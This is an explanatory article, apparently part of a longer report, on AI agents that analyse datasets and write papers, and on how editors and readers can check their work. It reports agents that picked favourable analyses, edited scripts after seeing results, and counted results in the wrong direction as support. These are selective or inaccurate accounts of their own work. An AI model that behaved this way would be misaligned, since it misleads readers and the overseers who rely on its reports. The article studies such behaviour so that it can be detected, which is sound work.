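The Data Journalist Agent, which Hahnel used to turn his datasets into popular stories, is given data but no instructions about what to look for. *Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a newsroom of seven agents. The Detective searches the web for context, the Analyst runs as many analyses as the data can support, and the Editor decides which findings lead the story. The Designer and the Programmer produce the charts, pictures and web page, and the Auditor looks for broken layout. The Inspector links each sentence or chart to the code or web source behind it.

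For one story, the system combined the 2026 World Cup schedule with the usual climate at each venue and heat warnings from the players' union. It found that about four in ten matches would be played at venues with an extremely high heat risk. The article also made clear that these were typical conditions and not a forecast, a kind of limit that summaries often leave out.

Lin and colleagues produced 18 articles with Claude Opus 4.7 and paired each with a published human article on the same data. Fifty-three readers each compared one pair without knowing which article came from the system. Thirty-nine preferred the system's article, 13 preferred the human one, and one had no preference. About two-thirds of the readers found the Inspector's links helpful, and a quarter found them distracting.

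A separate AI verifier could trace 93% of the system's claims to their evidence, compared with 25% of those in the human-written articles, which came without full analysis code. Lin and colleagues stress that this measures whether a claim can be traced, not whether it is correct. The readers' ratings don't measure accuracy either, so the study gives no error rate.

Dividing the work between the Analyst and the Editor also allows selective reporting, which the Inspector's links would not reveal. An article could reduce this problem by stating how many comparisons the Analyst made. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026) suggests a similar remedy for cherry-picked data, in which software draws the omitted points next to the selected ones.

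Some of what the system left out was not in its data. A reporter writing about repair cafés, where volunteers fix broken household goods, blamed manufacturers for keeping tools and parts from repairers. The system ranked the items that volunteers managed to fix but gave no cause. The reporter's article was more informative, but the system had only the table to work from and was right to leave the cause open.

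### Correct arithmetic on early data

An instant summary covers only the data that has arrived so far, which may not be representative of the full set. For example, if the nurses' team posts its first 600 answers, nurses with the worst shifts may not have had time to reply.

Figures from a new epidemic can mislead even if every record is accurate. Suppose a disease has 10,000 recorded cases, and the total has doubled every week, from 2,500 two weeks ago to 5,000 last week. The disease kills 4% of patients, exactly two weeks after they enter the records. The deaths so far therefore all come from the first 2,500 cases:

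0.04 × 2,500 = 100.

An agent that divides the deaths to date by the cases to date gets

100 / 10,000 = 1%.

The division is correct, and both numbers match the file. But another 300 of the 7,500 newer patients will die, and they still count as survivors.

Repeating the analysis a week later would not reveal the mistake. Cases and deaths would both have doubled, so the estimate would still be 1%. If the disease instead stopped spreading today, the summaries would show 2% next week and 4% the week after. Readers might conclude that the disease was becoming deadlier, although its true fatality rate had not changed.

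Dividing the deaths by the cases two weeks earlier gives the right answer here. In a real outbreak, nobody may know the delay at first, and the fatality rate may look too high because tests miss mild cases. Until the delay is known, a summary could state that 100 of the 10,000 people with recorded infections have died so far and that the outcome for most of the others is unknown. It should not call the 1% a fatality rate.

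### Data that cannot give a rate

The fatality figure becomes accurate over time, but gathering more voluntary reports of side effects doesn't make them more suitable for calculating a rate. FAERS doesn't record how many people use each drug. Vaccines have a separate US reporting system, VAERS, and health officials often know how many doses people have received. But dividing the reports by the doses still doesn't show how often the vaccine causes harm.

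Suppose a million older people receive a vaccine that has no effect on the heart. If 5 in 1,000 people of that age have a heart attack each year, then about 96 of the million will have one in the week after vaccination by coincidence:

1,000,000 × 0.005 / 52 ≈ 96.

If doctors and relatives report a quarter of these heart attacks, the database will contain 24 reports. An agent might divide the reports by the number of doses and write that the vaccine causes 24 heart attacks per million doses, when the true number is zero. The figure also undercounts heart attacks after vaccination, because 72 were never reported.

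The file lacks the information needed to tell whether the vaccine raises the risk of heart attack, so better wording cannot fix the summary. To find out, researchers need health records that capture heart attacks whether or not anyone suspects the vaccine. They can then compare people soon after vaccination with similar unvaccinated people, or with the same people at other times. The summary can still describe what people reported and point out an unusual pattern that deserves such a study.

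The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff a language-model assistant called Elsa in June 2025, and listed summarising side-effect reports among its uses. The US health department's 2025 inventory of AI projects included a tool, still in development, that would look for patterns in VAERS and suggest hypotheses about vaccine injuries. Such tools could help reviewers find an important description among thousands of pages of free text. But they could also produce plausible hypotheses faster than researchers can test them, and the tests would need other data.

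### What a summary should carry

A responsible summary gives readers, and any program that rewrites it, the limits that a raw dataset lacks. For the nurses' survey, it might contain:

- **Data version and time:** Version 1.0, which the team posted on 3 March. The agent read it at 14:05 that day.
- **Sample:** 2,000 nurses in one region, out of 5,000 whom the team invited.
- **Result and uncertainty:** Nurses on rotating shifts reported 24 minutes less sleep on average (95% confidence interval 18 to 30). The survey cannot show that the shifts caused the difference.
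- **Search:** The agent made 14 comparisons and chose this one after seeing the results. A link leads to the other 13.
- **Not checked:** Nobody has reviewed the code, and the agent did not examine whether nurses who ignored the survey sleep differently.
- **Status:** Current. A permanent address shows any correction or withdrawal.

The list should stay specific to the dataset, since general warnings that more research is needed would make the useful ones harder to notice. The most important limits should also be in the same sentence as the result, because people and programs often copy a single sentence. Each further rewrite can distort that sentence more. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five.

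The depositors could check the summary, since they know the data best. *Writing science that humans and machines can read* (Parkinson, 2026) proposes something similar for papers, where an AI system would draft a structured summary of what the researchers studied, how they tested it and the main numbers, and the authors would correct it. Parkinson found that models confuse the species a paper tests with those it only mentions, and sometimes match a method to the wrong result. For a new dataset, the agent could post its draft marked as unchecked until the depositors approve it. But the depositors may not want to correct an analysis they never requested, so the draft must be safe to read without their help.

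If the nurses' team later corrects its data, the publisher should mark the old summary as replaced and keep it at the same address with a link to the new one. Websites and AI agents that reuse the summary can check its status automatically before they show it. Nobody can recall a screenshot or an email, so the summary's text should include its date, data version and address. For epidemic data, the publisher could also set an expiry date, perhaps a week ahead, after which websites stop displaying the figures.

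## How can a machine-made analysis be checked?

An agent that writes a careful summary also fills in the summary's labels, including how many comparisons it made and what nobody has checked. To check the agent's account, a reader needs the code, the logs, a repeat of the run, or a plan stored before the data arrived. Each catches a different kind of error, and an analysis can pass most of these checks and still be wrong.

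### Does the number come from the data?

Provenance links each reported number to the data and code that produced it, as the clickable numbers in data-to-paper do. A checker tests this link by re-executing the analysis. They confirm that the data file is the version named in the paper, install the same software, run the saved code and compare the output with the text. If the nurses' paper reports 24 minutes and the code prints 24, the agent did not invent the number or copy it wrongly.

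Software can do some of the checking before publication. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for brain-imaging research in which a language model drafts the text but fixed code does the calculations. The code then compares every number in the draft with the saved results and discards any that differ. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents Brain Researcher, a platform for the same field. It saves each run's plan, software versions, evidence, outputs and logs in one bundle, so that an outsider can inspect the analysis without repeating it.

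One of Chen's own studies shows how an error can survive all this record-keeping. A collaborator had predicted that schizophrenia alters connections between brain networks more than connections within them. After a server fault, the job went to a general-purpose coding agent, which tested the prediction under many specifications. The agent counted every p-value below 0.05 as support, even when the difference was in the opposite direction, so nearly all the results appeared to support the prediction. Rerunning the code would have repeated the error, and the automated review missed it. A person found it by reading the code and outputs. After the correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the prediction. These included every comparison that used two of the four connectivity measures and none that used the other two.

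A correct calculation can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose one hospital scanned most of the patients in a study and another scanned most of the healthy volunteers. A difference between the scanners would look like an effect of the disease. Wei and colleagues built 42 test claims with this flaw and compared CONFIRM with four other ways of deciding what to report, two based on language models and two on simple rules. The four alternatives accepted 79% to 100% of the flawed claims. The language models accepted them even though they had received the figures linking site to diagnosis.

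CONFIRM rejected all 42. It applies five fixed checks, called gates, and one of them fails any claim where the groups differ by site and the analysis does not adjust for it. The others check whether:

- the result survives a correction for every test the agent ran
- the sample was large enough
- at least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses agree
- the effect appears again in other people

Across 150 claims with flaws of several kinds, CONFIRM accepted at most 3%, compared with 23% to 38% for the alternatives. This comparison favours CONFIRM, because the team designed the flaws to violate the kinds of requirement its gates enforce. None of the gates would detect that an agent had ignored survey weights. At its strictest setting, CONFIRM also withheld 59% of the claims that published research supports. Of these, 87% had failed to replicate in the second dataset, but that does not show how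 many were false and how many were real effects the data were too limited to confirm.

### Was anything hidden?

Rerunning the analysis checks only the code the agent saved. To find out whether the agent tried other analyses first, a checker needs the execution log, a complete record of what the agent ran, the output it received, the choices it made and what it discarded.

In the auditor test by Luo and colleagues, this record raised accuracy from 53.7% with the manuscript alone to 81.5% with the logs and code. The auditor was a language model, and half of the examples it judged had a hidden flaw. The flaws were the four pitfalls from the team's earlier tests and undisclosed changes to the dataset. The logs and code helped with all five kinds.

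Real auditing would be harder. Some of the flaws rarely or never occurred in the systems' own work, so the team created them by altering normal runs. The auditor also had written rules for spotting each flaw, and it might do worse on flaws the rules didn't cover.

Most of an auditor's flags can be wrong even if it classifies 80% of papers correctly. Suppose 10 of 100 submissions are flawed and the auditor is 80% accurate on both flawed and sound papers. It will flag 8 of the flawed papers and 18 of the 90 sound ones, so 18 of its 26 flags will be false alarms. An editor can use the flags to decide which logs a person should read, but should not reject a paper because of one. Still, the improvement is large enough to support Luo and colleagues' recommendation that journals require complete logs and code for AI-run studies, though they acknowledge that storage and proprietary systems could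 make this difficult.

Logs also record when an agent made its choices. Gunsilius and colleagues examined the steps of nearly 3,000 agent runs on the minimum-wage data. They found that 97.9% of the agents ran an analysis before writing any script file, and about 23.5% edited the script for their final analysis after starting the report. The paper from such a run might describe a single planned test, but the log would show that the agent had already seen results.

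A log that lists every command can still omit the reason for a choice, because the GPT models return only summaries of their reasoning. A log also covers only one run, so readers cannot tell from it whether the researcher discarded others. The company that runs the agent could supply an independent count of runs, but only for those on its own service.

### Was the result picked from many?

A checker without a full log can still assess how unusual the result is among the analyses someone might reasonably have run. Miao and colleagues measure this with the m-value, short for "multiverse value". It is the probability that a plausible analysis path, meaning one complete set of defensible choices, gives a claim at least as extreme as the reported one.

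Suppose there are 1,000 defensible analyses of the nurses' survey, and a paper reports that rotating shifts reduce sleep by 24 minutes. If 15 of the 1,000 show a reduction of 24 minutes or more, the m-value is

2 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.03.

The doubling allows for extreme results in either direction, as in an ordinary two-sided p-value. A small m-value means few defensible analyses would have given such a strong result.

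Listing all those analyses by hand would be impractical, so Miao and colleagues sample them with AI agents, a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they used the 4,392 specifications that passed review, from the agents with opposing beliefs and another 20 agents with no stated view. The m-value of a published result is twice the share of these specifications whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction.

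The agents' results varied widely. Miao and colleagues compared them by z-score, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. A z-score above about 2 or below about −2 is statistically significant at the 5% level. The middle 95% of the z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9. Defensible analyses of the same survey can therefore indicate that immigration reduces support for welfare, increases it, or has no clear effect.

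The team then compared this range with 897 results from 42 human research teams. If the human results were typical of the range, about 5% would have an m-value below 0.05 and 1% would be below 0.01. The actual figures were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among the human results that were statistically significant, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

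A low m-value has possible explanations other than selection. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried. The agents' analyses had also passed a review for major errors, while the human ones had not gone through that review. One team reported a z-score of −12.2, which has an m-value of 0.03. That could come from selection or from a standard error that is too small. A low m-value is a reason to look at how a team got its result, but it isn't evidence about the team's motives.

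The m-value also depends on which agents do the sampling. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views could make an extreme anti-immigration result look normal, with no change in the data or the paper. Miao and colleagues accept this dependence and ask anyone who reports an m-value to describe the models and instructions behind it. When they rebuilt the comparison set with GPT-5.4, the new set agreed with the original on 93% of decisions about which human results fell below 0.05. The original set cost about $100 and can be reused for any paper on the same question and data.

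### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues test for selection more directly, by finding out whether the agent would have chosen the same analysis if its p-value had been worse. A person cannot forget the data and start again, but an agent can. The procedure has five steps:

1. Save the agent's chosen analysis, its p-value and its code.
2. Draw many smaller random samples from the data, without including anyone twice in the same sample.
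3. Run the saved code on each sample. If the p-value is as small as the original or smaller, the sample is favourable.
4. Start a fresh copy of the agent on samples of both kinds, with the original instructions, and let it choose an analysis.
5. Ask it to describe its choice, then show it the original analysis and ask whether the two match.

The aim is to estimate the *selection multiplier*, λ. This is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when the p-value looks this favourable, divided by the probability that it chooses the analysis overall. If λ is 1, the p-value made no difference to the choice.

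The corrected p-value follows from Bayes' rule. Assume that there is no real effect, and let u be the p-value that the agent reported. A reader needs to know how often the p-value would be u or smaller among the occasions when the agent chooses this analysis:

Pr(p ≤ u, given chosen) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(chosen, given p ≤ u) / Pr(chosen).

When there is no effect and the test is valid, a p-value of u or smaller occurs with probability u, so the first term on the right is simply u. The remaining fraction is λ. Therefore

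corrected p = u × λ.

Suppose an agent reports that nurses on rotating shifts have more back pain, with p = 0.03. In the replays, it chooses this analysis in 48% of the favourable samples and 19.1% of the others. If shifts had no effect, 3% of samples would be favourable, so the agent would choose the analysis overall in

0.03 × 48% + 0.97 × 19.1% ≈ 20%

of samples. This makes λ equal to 48/20, or 2.4, and the corrected p-value is

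0.03 × 2.4 = 0.072,

or about 0.07. The result is no longer significant.

Some results remain statistically significant after the correction. In the policy-brief test, GPT-6-Luna reported a negative effect of immigration with a p-value of 0.0123. The replays gave a λ of 2.42, so the corrected p-value is about 0.03.

The m-value of that same result is 0.23, which looks unremarkable. About 12% of the analyses in the comparison set were at least as negative, so the result was not extreme, even though the agent had picked the strongest of six. The two methods can disagree because they vary different things:

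| Measure | Kept the same | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary p-value | The analysis | The data |
| m-value | The data | The analysis |
| Corrected p-value | The agent and its instructions | The data, and with them the agent's choice |

The replay test, which also accounts for the limited number of replays, reduced GPT-6-Luna's share of significant findings from 98% to 5.1% in the trials with no effects. On data from real experiments with a treatment that had no effect, it reduced the share from 97.1% to 5.9%.

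The replay test also misses more real effects than a planned test. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the replay test gave a significant result in 49.5% of trials, while a single pre-planned test of employment did so in 78.8%. When researchers know the question beforehand, planning the test is better than correcting for the search.

### What replays assume and cost

The correction assumes that the p-value would have been valid if someone had chosen the test in advance, so it cannot repair wrong weights or faulty code. The data must consist of independent people or groups, which excludes time series and most maps. The agent must describe its analyses accurately, and its bias toward favourable results must be about as strong in the small samples as in the full data.

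The agent's instructions must not depend on the data. If a person reads the first result, rewords the request and runs the agent again, the replays do not account for the person's decision to reword it.

The method also works only if the agent chooses the same analysis fairly often. In the trials with no effects, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again in about 10% of the favourable samples and 0.3% of the others. For 19 of the 99 datasets, it never chose the original analysis again, so the team could not estimate λ. Gunsilius and colleagues warn that requests like "find me something interesting" make this problem worse. An agent triggered by a new deposit may have that kind of instruction.

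Each finding needs its own replays. The team used 640 per dataset in its main test, 1,000 for the immigration result and 3,000 for the minimum-wage study. If each replay cost $1.68, as one of Miao's agent runs did, 640 would cost about $1,075, though the price depends on the model and the task. Even after 3,000 replays, the minimum-wage result remained uncertain. The correction raised GPT-6-Luna's p-value from 0.025 to 0.043, but the upper limit of that estimate was 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A checker also needs access to the same model, so the correction may become impossible once the company withdraws that model.

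### Can the choice be fixed beforehand?

Preregistration makes most of this unnecessary if the agent's instructions specify the outcome, sample, adjustments and test before it sees any results. CONFIRM stores these choices in a file, along with the expected direction of the effect, the number of tests and the thresholds for each gate. Before reading any outcomes, it locks the file and computes a hash, a short code that would change if even one adjustment were changed.

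A failed claim can lead to a new plan, but the original verdict stands. In one case, CONFIRM withheld the claim that the fluid-filled spaces in the brain are larger in older people, because the version of the image-processing software varied with age and the plan had not adjusted for it. The language model then proposed plans that adjusted for the software version, and these passed, including on people whose data CONFIRM had held back. Each new attempt makes the correction for multiple testing stricter.

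A hash of an analysis plan shows that the plan has not changed since someone computed the hash, but it doesn't show when that was or what the agent had already seen. An independent archive can supply the date. The agent's log can show what it had opened by then, as long as the log covers all its earlier work on the data. Because an agent can easily write a hundred plans, readers need to see every plan registered for the project, including those that failed.

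A pipeline can also depart from its preregistered plan. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) reports on a machine-learning study that was meant to keep its results closed until all sixty training runs had finished. Instead, the pipeline evaluated each model as soon as it was ready. The outcomes could therefore have been inspected before the final verdict and before a late correction that changed a total in the study's files from 1,224 to 2,448. The paper discloses all this and reports that the scientific protocol was not changed in response to the results, but readers have to trust that report.

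Software can restrict when an analysis gets access to the test data. In two of the studies in *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), the program that loads the test data opens them only if the registered plan is in place and unmodified, and the request comes from the evaluation script that the researchers froze beforehand.

Holding back part of the data for a final test lets an agent explore the rest freely, but makes the test less precise. If the nurses' team releases 1,000 answers and holds back 1,000, the margin of error on the held-back half will be √2 times as large as on the full survey, so the interval around the 24-minute difference would widen from ±6 minutes to about ±8.5. That difference would still be significant, but a difference of 8 minutes would be significant only in the full survey.

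Wei and colleagues found that testing claims on new people can change the results substantially. CONFIRM wrote and ran 289 analysis plans, and 74 of the claims passed all five gates. When the team retested those 74 claims on data held back from other people, only 25% passed all five gates again, although 63% passed the replication gate. Some failures may reflect smaller groups, but the "confirmed" label did not guarantee that a claim would meet the same standard in new data.

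### When the model has already seen the data

Preregistration and held-back data work best when whoever chooses the question does not know the answer, but a language model may have learned about a well-known public dataset during training. In the minimum-wage tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the original study in 18.7% of its logs, and it may have recognised the data in others without mentioning it.

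Suppose that, by chance, people with low vitamin D in NHANES report more depression, and someone publishes this as a finding. A model trained on the paper then registers a plan to test the link on a random half of the same survey's data that it has never opened. The test will probably succeed, because the published result already included the people in that half. The model's result therefore adds almost no evidence, even though it followed its plan.

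Disguising the data can help prevent a model from recognising a published study. Before using the three real experiments, Gunsilius and colleagues removed identifying names, renamed the variables and changed the years. They then searched the logs of all 24,542 sessions for the studies' authors and titles and found no mention of them. This is evidence that the models did not recognise the studies, but not proof, since a model can use a published result without naming the source.

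New data are safer because a model cannot have trained on answers that the nurses gave last week. The best time to register a plan and hold back part of the survey data is therefore before the team posts the data. Once papers about the survey appear, later models may learn their findings, which makes a plan written by one of those models less useful as a check.

### Can the deposit help?

Some checks depend on information that is easiest to supply when someone posts the data. In *Reading the Data Back*, Kulikowski (2026) proposes machine-readable descriptions of individual variables. Each description would record what kind of values the variable contains and which published analyses used it and how. It would also include the evidence for each entry and whether anyone has reviewed it. A program could then check whether a paper's statistical model suits its data.

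A study of hate crimes in India, for example, used ordinary linear regression to analyse the number of crimes. A straight line can fall below zero, and when Kulikowski rebuilt the model, it predicted a negative number of crimes for 29% of the observations. But the study also included a repeat of the analysis with a model designed for counts, and a linear model can still estimate an average effect well. A useful description therefore has to link to both analyses.

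Kulikowski ran a simpler version of this check on all 4,868 deposits that six political-science journals had in their online collections in early July 2026. The software looked for linear models of outcomes that are counts, proportions, yes-or-no answers or ratings:

| Result of the check | Deposits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No regression found in the code | 1,901 | 39% |
| Regression found, but no matching outcome column | 1,527 | 31% |
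| Outcome matched, no flag | 475 | 10% |
| Outcome matched, at least one flag | 965 | 20% |

The software could check only the 1,440 deposits in the last two rows. It could not assess 88% of the 3,903 deposits without a flag, so readers can infer little about a paper from the lack of a flag.

A flagged analysis may still be sound. Most flags concerned the use of linear models for yes-or-no answers and ratings, which many researchers defend. Claude checked a sample of 119 flags of the less disputed kinds, counts and proportions, against the data and code and upheld 66 (55%). False alarms included ages and rankings that the software had misclassified as counts. The 55% does not apply to all 965 deposits, because the sample left out the more disputed kinds. The rate may also be lower in other collections, since Kulikowski developed the rules on this one.

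Better descriptions of the data would remove some of the guesswork. In columns with few distinct values, the software treats numbers such as 99 and 999 as missing answers. That would be right for the nurses' survey, but it could delete residents aged 99 from a survey of care homes. If depositors stated in machine-readable form that 99 means "no answer", the software would not have to guess. They could identify the survey weights in the same way.

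Language models could help link published papers to the data columns in existing deposits. Kulikowski gave several models the text of published papers and descriptions of the deposited columns, but not the code. Claude Opus 5 found the right outcome column, or an accepted variant of it, in all 35 test cases where one existed. A person would still need to review the links, but would not have to make them all by hand.

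### A checklist for readers and editors

- **Rerun the code** on the exact version of the data that the paper names, and ask the authors to explain any difference.
- **Check the basics against the codebook**, including the number of people, the missing-value codes, the survey weights and the direction of the effect. A rerun will repeat any mistake in these.
- **Ask for the full log**, and for the number of runs that the authors started and discarded.
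- **Find out when the agent chose its question.** If it had already seen the outcomes, treat the p-value as exploratory unless the authors have corrected it for the search.
- **Ask what else the agent could have reported.** Depending on the budget, the authors could supply every specification, an m-value, a replay correction or a test on new people.
- **Compare a preregistered plan with the paper.** Look for an independent date, and for earlier papers that reported the same result from the same data.
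- **Name a person who has read the code** and will answer questions about it.

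## Should the data stay open, and on what terms?

Most of the checks on that list take an editor or reader hours per paper, and an agent can produce another paper in less time. Several groups have therefore proposed broader rules that would limit who gets the data, what journals accept or what earns credit. All sides agree that records that could identify patients need protection, but they disagree about data that could safely be public.

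### Making researchers apply

Spick and colleagues, who counted the surge in papers using nine health datasets, want controlled access and mandatory preregistration for some data. Under controlled access, the data holder approves applicants or requires them to accept set conditions before releasing the files. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, describe the problem as circular because researchers share data partly so that others can catch fraud, but people use the same data to produce AI-written papers quickly.

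UK Biobank has been presented as a compromise between open and closed data. Applicants propose a health-related project in the public interest, and a committee reviews it. Researchers pay a fee, sign a legal agreement and usually work on UK Biobank's own cloud platform. Afterwards they return their results and print their application number in every paper. UK Biobank publishes the approved research questions, so readers can compare each paper with the question approved for it.

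Maupin and colleagues compared 321 UK Biobank papers from 2021 to 2025 with the research questions approved for them. About 7% had no valid application number, and 25% had drifted substantially from the approved question. The share that drifted rose from 12% in 2021 to 28% in 2025. The team picked topics that are common in formulaic papers, so these rates don't apply to UK Biobank research in general. Some of the drift may be legitimate, because UK Biobank can approve a change of plan without publishing it. The team wants UK Biobank to publish such changes and to cancel the registration of projects that stray too far.

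Requiring researchers to apply for data can also be a weak filter. *The advantages of UK Biobank's open‐access strategy for health research* describes access as "relatively permissive". UK Biobank's access committee checks that a project is viable and meets the access requirements, but doesn't try to select the best questions.

The access rules that Spick and colleagues list for each dataset allow a rough test of whether applications prevent a surge:

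| Access to individual records | Datasets modelled | Datasets with a surge |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 17 | 4 |
| Registration, application, credentials or licence | 14 | 5 |

TriNetX requires an institutional licence, yet papers using it increased eightfold. Two of the five restricted datasets, UK Biobank and FinnGen, also offer open summaries of their genetic results, which the formulaic papers typically used. If both count as open, the figures become 6 of 19 and 3 of 12. Neither set of figures shows a clear benefit from restricting access. The comparison is crude, because many of the open datasets hold molecular data that don't suit a simple paper about one exposure and one disease.

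Mandatory preregistration would give the data holder at least a list of planned tests to use in correcting for dataset decay, which an application alone does not provide. Everyone would have to register their comparisons before receiving the nurses' answers. The plans would have to be specific, since "shift work and health" could cover hundreds of papers. An agent can write specific plans quickly, so the holder might also need to charge a fee or limit the number of open plans per applicant.

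*Fifteen years of epidemiology in BMC Medicine* proposes a milder version, in which each request for data would include a short public protocol. The data holder would not use the protocol to judge the science or to refuse overlapping projects. This would provide the list without letting a committee decide which questions people may ask.

Any barrier also slows down the people who find mistakes. The more careful NHANES paper on vitamin D and depression might not have been written if it had required an application, a fee and a wait. Maupin and colleagues acknowledge that heavily restricted data are inequitable and could end up with users who share one view of a health issue. Restriction also comes too late for the existing NHANES rounds, which anyone could already have copied.

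*Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) describes some Japanese alternatives to open posting. The teams behind two national internet surveys, on Covid-19 and on tobacco, regularly invite outside collaborators but do not post the data. The J-MICC health study invites proposals from researchers who hold a particular government grant. Collaborators can learn the data's quirks from the people who collected them, which should prevent some of the errors with codes and weights. But J-MICC's calls exclude researchers who have a good question but lack the grant.

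### What open data make possible

In *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools in the fight*, *PLOS Medicine* editors Lumbard and Routledge (2025) argue for openness because shared data let outsiders find inconsistencies and implausible patterns. Since 2014, the journal has required authors to publish the data needed to replicate their findings, with exceptions for legal and ethical reasons.

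This argument is good for invented data but much weaker for formulaic papers, which usually use real data. The surge of NHANES papers continued even though anyone could check them against the NHANES data.

The two papers partly discuss different uses of the data. To check a published claim, a reader needs the data behind it, but not unlimited attempts at new questions. A data holder could therefore quickly approve requests to recheck a paper, with the paper's own methods as the analysis plan, and ask for a new plan only for new questions.

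Journals also enforce data-sharing rules poorly. Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* cites a study of 7,750 biomedical papers from 2015 to 2020. Only 9% promised to make all their data public, and 3% did so.

Open data also help people who could never collect the data themselves. *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* (Katanoda and Goto, 2026) calls public datasets a rare opportunity for early-career researchers and urges teachers to use them for practice in cleaning data and questioning AI output. It also warns that research with these datasets is "easy to start but difficult in practice", because many obvious questions have already been explored.

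*Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* makes a similar case for researchers in poorer countries, who can now study data that would be too expensive to gather locally. It also warns that they may build careers on rich countries' surveys while local health problems go unstudied. Journal rules would preserve more of the benefits of open data than limits on access would, since students could still practise on the data and critics could still check results.

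### Filters at the journal

The *Journal of Global Health* introduced a set of requirements called GRABDROP in July 2025. Authors who analyse a large public dataset must add a section to the paper and a table with five declarations. Katanoda and Goto object that AI can produce such explanations mechanically. This matters more for some of the declarations than for others:

| What authors must declare | How an editor could check it |
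|---|---|
| Each co-author's papers from big public datasets in the past three years | Search a publication database |
| What makes the study original | Judge it against earlier work |
| Other papers on similar questions in the same dataset | Search the literature |
| How they dealt with multiple testing | Read the full log, if there is one |
| How far they used AI chatbots, and for which parts | No reliable way |

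An AI system can answer all five convincingly, but a database search can still find twenty similar papers by the same co-author. The declaration about multiple testing is the easiest to get wrong in good faith, because authors may not know how many comparisons their agent tried. The journal says its approach assumes that authors report honestly. It also tells editors not to suspect a paper because it comes from a poorer country.

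*PLOS Medicine* offers advice instead of a form. *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets* (Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2025) lists ten points, including choosing the question before the dataset, preregistering the analysis and replicating the result in other datasets. It also recommends analysing all the relevant exposures or outcomes together. An author who followed this advice would publish one paper on 28 possible causes of depression, with one correction for multiple testing, rather than 28 papers with none.

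PLOS and Frontiers go further. According to Cunha and colleagues, PLOS journals automatically reject studies of existing health databases unless the studies include additional work that validates the results, such as an experiment. PLOS describes its policy more mildly, as common standards for the research question and the age of the data. Frontiers also requires additional work. Rumi Chunara, a researcher who sometimes uses public data, calls the policies reasonable in NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*.

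Some evidence suggests that rejection rules reduce what a journal publishes. Ide and Nakayama quote the editor-in-chief of *PLOS One* as saying that the rejection rate for such papers rose from 40% to 94%. Of every 1,000 submissions, the journal would previously have accepted 600 and would now accept 60. If 100 of the 1,000 deserved publication, it would now reject at least 40 good papers. Nobody has reported how many good papers there are, and Ide and Nakayama worry that the rule may shut out exploratory work.

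There is no evidence yet that the total number of formulaic papers has fallen. An author whom PLOS rejects can try another journal, and the counts by Spick and colleagues end in 2025, only months after these policies began. Requiring validation also favours well-funded teams, because a student with only a laptop can check a finding in a second public survey but cannot run an experiment.

### Who answers for the paper

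Rules on AI authorship are now fairly uniform. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, it bars AI systems as authors, holds people responsible for everything the AI produced, and asks them to disclose which tool they used and why. Of the 100 journals in *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, 97 ban AI authors and 96 require disclosure.

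These rules allow a person to submit a paper whose analysis and text were produced by an agent, as long as the person discloses this and takes responsibility for the paper. They do not allow a pipeline to submit papers that no one takes responsibility for. The *JCI*, a medical journal, now requires an AI statement in every paper it publishes. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*, promise that authors will face no penalty for using AI, which should make them more willing to disclose it.

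Few authors have disclosed using AI for writing so far. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the policies of 5,114 journals and estimated from word patterns how much AI-written text their papers contained. About 70% of the journals had a policy, usually one that required disclosure, but estimated AI use grew just as fast in those journals as in the rest. In a separate collection of full papers, only 76 of the 75,172 published since 2023 (0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but estimated use was still about 40 times higher.

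The study is better evidence about disclosure than about the value of the policies. It could not distinguish papers that AI wrote from papers in which AI only corrected the English, and it lacked the dates when journals adopted their policies. Most of the policies also allow AI writing, so the growth in AI writing doesn't show that authors broke them. Because the method analyzes wording, it cannot detect cases where an AI agent ran the analysis and the author wrote the text, a use that matters more for the errors in this field.

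Branas and Levine (2026), in *AI and authorship*, propose a stricter rule under which AI could help with most of the work, including code and data analysis, but people would have to supply the research question and the final conclusions. An agent that chose its own research question from the nurses' survey could not then produce a publishable paper, however good its statistics were.

Their boundary is hard to apply because they allow AI for "hypothesis generation" but forbid it for "seeding research questions", and an editor cannot tell from a manuscript which of the two happened. They also argue that machines reuse what they learned in training, so their questions would become repetitive. But the formulaic papers suggest that people working from a template also ask repetitive questions, and the Claude agents in the enzyme search noticed a pattern that nobody had told them to look for, regardless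 of who discovered it first. The case for having humans draw the conclusions is stronger, because somebody has to answer for a claim that turns out to be wrong.

### Preprint servers

Preprint servers post papers before peer review, so they are an obvious outlet for machine-made manuscripts. infoDOCKET's *AI content is tainting preprints* (2025) reports that in August 2025 arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, estimated that it rejected about 2% of submissions as the work of AI, paper mills or both. By July 2026, its rejection rate had risen, and the number of papers it held back for review had risen faster.

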